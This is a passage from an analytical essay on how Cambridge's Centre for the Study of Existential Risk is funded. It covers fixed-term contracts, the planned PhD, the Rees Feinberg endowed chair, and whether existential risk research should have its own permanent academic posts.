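Job titles are a poor guide to whether a post is permanent or who funds it. Shahar Avin, a long-serving CSER researcher, appears in Amadae's biography as a senior research associate and in the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* as an assistant research professor. The newer title sounds more like a faculty job, but a new title does not necessarily mean a new source of funding. CSER also still hires researchers on single grants. *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, another undated CSER advertisement, offers a post funded by the Grantham Foundation.

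A new doctorate may put more pressure on Cambridge than the master's does. The university lists October 2027 as the earliest start date for its PhD in Global Risk and Resilience, so a student who begins then and takes three years will finish in the autumn of 2030. If Hammer and Marcoci both started in 2025, their four-year contracts end in 2029, as does a three-year contract that began in September 2026. Unless Cambridge extends at least one of these contracts, none of the three holders will still be there when the first doctoral students submit. Academics in other departments could take over supervision, since the university wants supervisors from many disciplines, but they would have little time to run the programme as well.

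Teaching makes a centre only slightly harder to close. A university can end a one-year master's course by admitting no more students and teaching the last group until summer. Doctoral students would commit the university to supporting them for three or four years. Fee income is also risky, because it depends on students continuing to choose a new subject with an uncertain job market, and on overseas students getting visas.

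### The Rees Feinberg chair

CSER's endowment grew out of a friendship between Martin Rees and Carl Feinberg, an American who made his money in software. Feinberg admired Rees, who introduced him to the centre. According to the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Feinberg discussed with Rees and Connelly how best to help, and the talks led to the post of Rees Feinberg Professor of Global Risk within CSER. *Spotlight on cultivation*, part of the university's account of its fundraising in 2024–25, adds that Feinberg asked for Rees's name to be in the professorship's title.

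Feinberg worries about pandemics, nuclear confrontation, AI and the loss of a region's electricity to a flood or solar flare. Like James Martin, he believes in the cause he funds, but neither account of the gift connects him with effective altruism. His other giving fits an older kind of philanthropy. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Carl P. Feinberg Professorship Established in the School of Natural Sciences* announced that he had endowed a chair in theoretical physics, held by Juan Maldacena. Feinberg describes both gifts as investments in civilisation, with physics advancing it and CSER helping to preserve it.

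Cambridge describes the endowment only as "multi-million-dollar". The endowments of other chairs suggest how large it would need to be. The Cambridge University Reporter (2025) records £3.6 million from the Irish government for a chair in Irish history and £4.2 million from a memorial trust for one in cancer medicine. At 4 per cent, these would yield £144,000 and £168,000 a year. Matching the Irish endowment would have cost Feinberg about $4.8 million at the exchange rate of the time. A gift of $2 million would also be "multi-million-dollar", but would yield only about £60,000 a year, half the cost of a professor.

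Two decades earlier, Cambridge had accepted at least £3.2 million from the charitable foundation of Winton, an investment firm, to endow a chair in a related subject, the Professorship of the Public Understanding of Risk (University of Cambridge, 2005). The proposal for the chair treated probability and statistics as the proper language of risk and stressed how many people need basic training in it. That case is much easier to make to a university than the case for studying human extinction, which has never happened and so provides no statistics.

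Before a gift can create a Cambridge chair, the vice-chancellor must publish a notice accepting the money, a central board must propose the professorship, and the university's governing body of academics and senior staff must approve it. The April 2025 notice of gifts includes the Irish and cancer chairs but not Feinberg's. Neither of the university's accounts of his gift gives a date for formally establishing the chair or names a professor.

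The Rees Feinberg chair probably had no holder by the summer of 2026. Amadae is the obvious candidate, but *Professor S. M. Amadae*, a 2026 profile from the Institute for Technology and Humanity, describes her only as professor and director. The institute's staff list gives her title as professor of international and global history. That was Connelly's title at Columbia and is probably a leftover, so the website is not a very careful record. Still, the university would probably have publicised an appointment to a new chair named after Rees.

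Even an endowed chair may not be permanent. Cambridge established the Irish history chair "in perpetuity", so each professor will have a successor. It proposed the cancer chair for a "single tenure" at first, which hardly affects the first professor but means that the post lapses when they leave. The university will make that chair perpetual once the donor has paid in full. In July 2026 it proposed a computer science chair for a single tenure although endowment income will pay the whole salary, according to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices by the General Board* (2026). The university often makes single-tenure chairs perpetual later.

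### Capital instead of promises

Every earlier funder of CSER gave it money to spend over a fixed period. Feinberg's gift needs no renewal, so the funding does not depend on whether Feinberg approves of what the professor writes.

Cambridge will also have less reason to close the subject down, because it cannot simply use a fund for a professor of global risk to pay for a professor of another subject. Changing the purpose of such a fund usually takes a formal procedure and a good reason. FHI had no comparable fund when Oxford closed it.

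The endowment pays for only one professor, who will still need grants for researchers, conferences and perhaps an assistant. Future holders could also work on subjects other than extinction. Cambridge leaves the choice of professor to a board of electors, and the Irish history chair is open to anyone who works in the general field. If the same applies here, the electors could choose an expert on earthquakes or insurance, since "global risk" covers both.

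The chair might also solve the problem of the directorship. If one person held both jobs, the endowment would cover the director's salary, and CSER could spend its share of the fees on teachers. On the figures above, CSER would then need 23 students instead of 35. But the electors might prefer an outstanding scholar who does not want to manage a centre.

The Bennett Institute for Public Policy, also at Cambridge, offers a model of what might come next for CSER. In July 2025 the university approved a perpetual professorship of public policy, and the institute's own fund will pay the full salary. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices by the General Board* (2025) describes the post as key to launching a new department, the Bennett School of Public Policy. The professor will spend about 30 per cent of their time on teaching, help with two master's courses and develop a doctorate. CSER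 now has a master's course, a planned doctorate and money for a chair, but it has no department. Public policy also had the advantage that many universities already taught it.

Rees called Feinberg's gift "a step towards" making CSER a permanent feature of the university, which seems about right. Amadae hopes other donors will match it. Two more chairs at the Irish price of £3.6 million each would cost £7.2 million, less than Open Philanthropy gave GPI in its first five years.

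### Tenured friends elsewhere

Outside Cambridge, most people with secure jobs who work on existential risk were hired to work on something else. They usually won tenure in an established discipline and then took up the subject, which tenured academics can do without a funder's permission.

Daniel Holz, a physicist at the University of Chicago who works on black holes and gravitational waves, founded the university's Existential Risk Laboratory. Stephen Luby, an infectious-disease specialist at Stanford, teaches a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" with Paul Edwards, a historian of technology. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* describes a two-year, $1.5 million grant to build on that course. The money was for student fellowships, research, careers advice, speakers and support for faculty, but it did not create a professorship in the subject.

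David Denkenberger, a mechanical engineer at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, studies how to feed people if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption blocks the sun. Climate scientists such as Alan Robock of Rutgers University in New Jersey have studied nuclear winter for decades while holding ordinary posts in their own field. The founding directors of Heidelberg's centre for the apocalypse were likewise already professors of other subjects. In Stockholm, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has been a university professor while leading the Institute for Futures Studies, where researchers work on population ethics and future generations. The institute is an independent foundation, so long-term jobs there would not be university posts.

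The table lists only some of the permanent posts. Universities seldom publish which account pays a particular professor, so for ordinary posts the last column gives the employer instead.

| Holder | University | Home discipline | Post defined by existential risk? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None announced (Rees Feinberg chair) | Cambridge | Any, within global risk | Yes, under a broader name | Feinberg's endowment |
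| S. M. Amadae | Helsinki | Political science | No | University |
| Matthew Connelly | Columbia | History | No | University |
| Daniel Holz | Chicago | Physics | No | University |
| Stephen Luby | Stanford | Medicine | No | University |
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Computer science | No | University |
| David Denkenberger | Canterbury, New Zealand | Mechanical engineering | No | University |
| Hilary Greaves | Oxford | Philosophy | No | University |
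| Richard Pettigrew | Bristol | Philosophy | No | University |
| Keith Hyams | Warwick | Politics | No | University |
| Robert Folger | Heidelberg | Romance languages | No | University |

People sometimes say that the field has many supporters with tenure but almost no tenure lines, meaning posts that a university will fill again with someone in the same subject. The examples fit this description, since ten people have posts in other disciplines and the one chair in the subject appears to be empty.

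The ten names cannot show how many such friends there are, and some are more closely involved than others. Pettigrew is a critic of longtermism, and Folger studies how people imagine the end of the world, so a strict count would leave out at least one of them. A loose count would add dozens of professors of computer science and public health whose work might prevent a catastrophe. But the second half of the claim depends only on the number of chairs in the subject itself. Even if three or four universities had created other chairs with little notice, the friends would still greatly outnumber the chairs.

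Professors friendly to the field also have other duties. If ten of them each gave a fifth of their time to existential risk, their time would equal two full-time posts. Some give much more than that, but nobody requires them to, and they can return to their earlier research if they lose interest.

### Whether the field should have its own posts

The main argument for separate posts is that when a scholar leaves, their successor may not work on existential risk. Huw Price used the security of his philosophy chair to help found CSER. When he retired in 2020, the chair passed to Alexander Bird, best known for his work on metaphysics and the philosophy of science. The philosophy faculty had no duty to appoint someone else who would found centres like CSER. Similarly, if Holz retires, Chicago will probably look for another physicist.

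Young scholars have the more immediate problem of fitting into an existing department. Someone with a doctorate on how a pandemic, a war and a failed harvest might combine has to persuade a politics or biology department that the work belongs there. Many sensibly choose a narrower topic. Cambridge's new PhD adds to the problem, because its graduates will be qualified in global risk but have almost no global risk departments to apply to. If the programme admitted four students a year and the Rees Feinberg professor stayed for 20 years, about 80 people would start the doctorate for each vacancy in the chair. The university sensibly lists governments, charities and consultancies as likely careers, as well as academic jobs.

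Secure posts in the field would also make criticism safer. Cremer and Kemp reported that junior researchers feared offending the few foundations that might fund their next contract. A professor whose salary comes from an endowment can offend those foundations without losing that salary, and could also write references for younger critics and sit on the committees that hire them.

However, the existing arrangement has kept the subject in contact with experts in other fields. For example, other climate scientists check the work of a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter, and they do not care whether the result helps anyone's cause. A small department of existential risk would have to find its examiners and referees among a few dozen people who mostly know one another, so tenure would protect weak work as well as brave work.

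The field might also create permanent posts in the wrong subject. If Oxford had endowed a chair in human enhancement in 2006, when FHI was working on that subject, the university would still have to fill the chair today. A title as broad as "global risk" reduces this danger.

Donors who think the danger is close may still prefer to spend the capital over ten years, because this would buy two and a half times as much research as a 4 per cent yield. The case for this is strong if a donor is confident about the timing, but much weaker otherwise.

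A university can avoid part of the choice through a joint appointment. A volcanologist, for example, could hold a permanent post in earth sciences with a written duty to spend half their time on global risk. Other volcanologists would judge the research, and the duty would pass to the next holder. Departments willing to share a job are hard to find when a centre has nothing to offer in return. CSER can now offer teaching income and students, so Cambridge is probably the best place to try a joint appointment.
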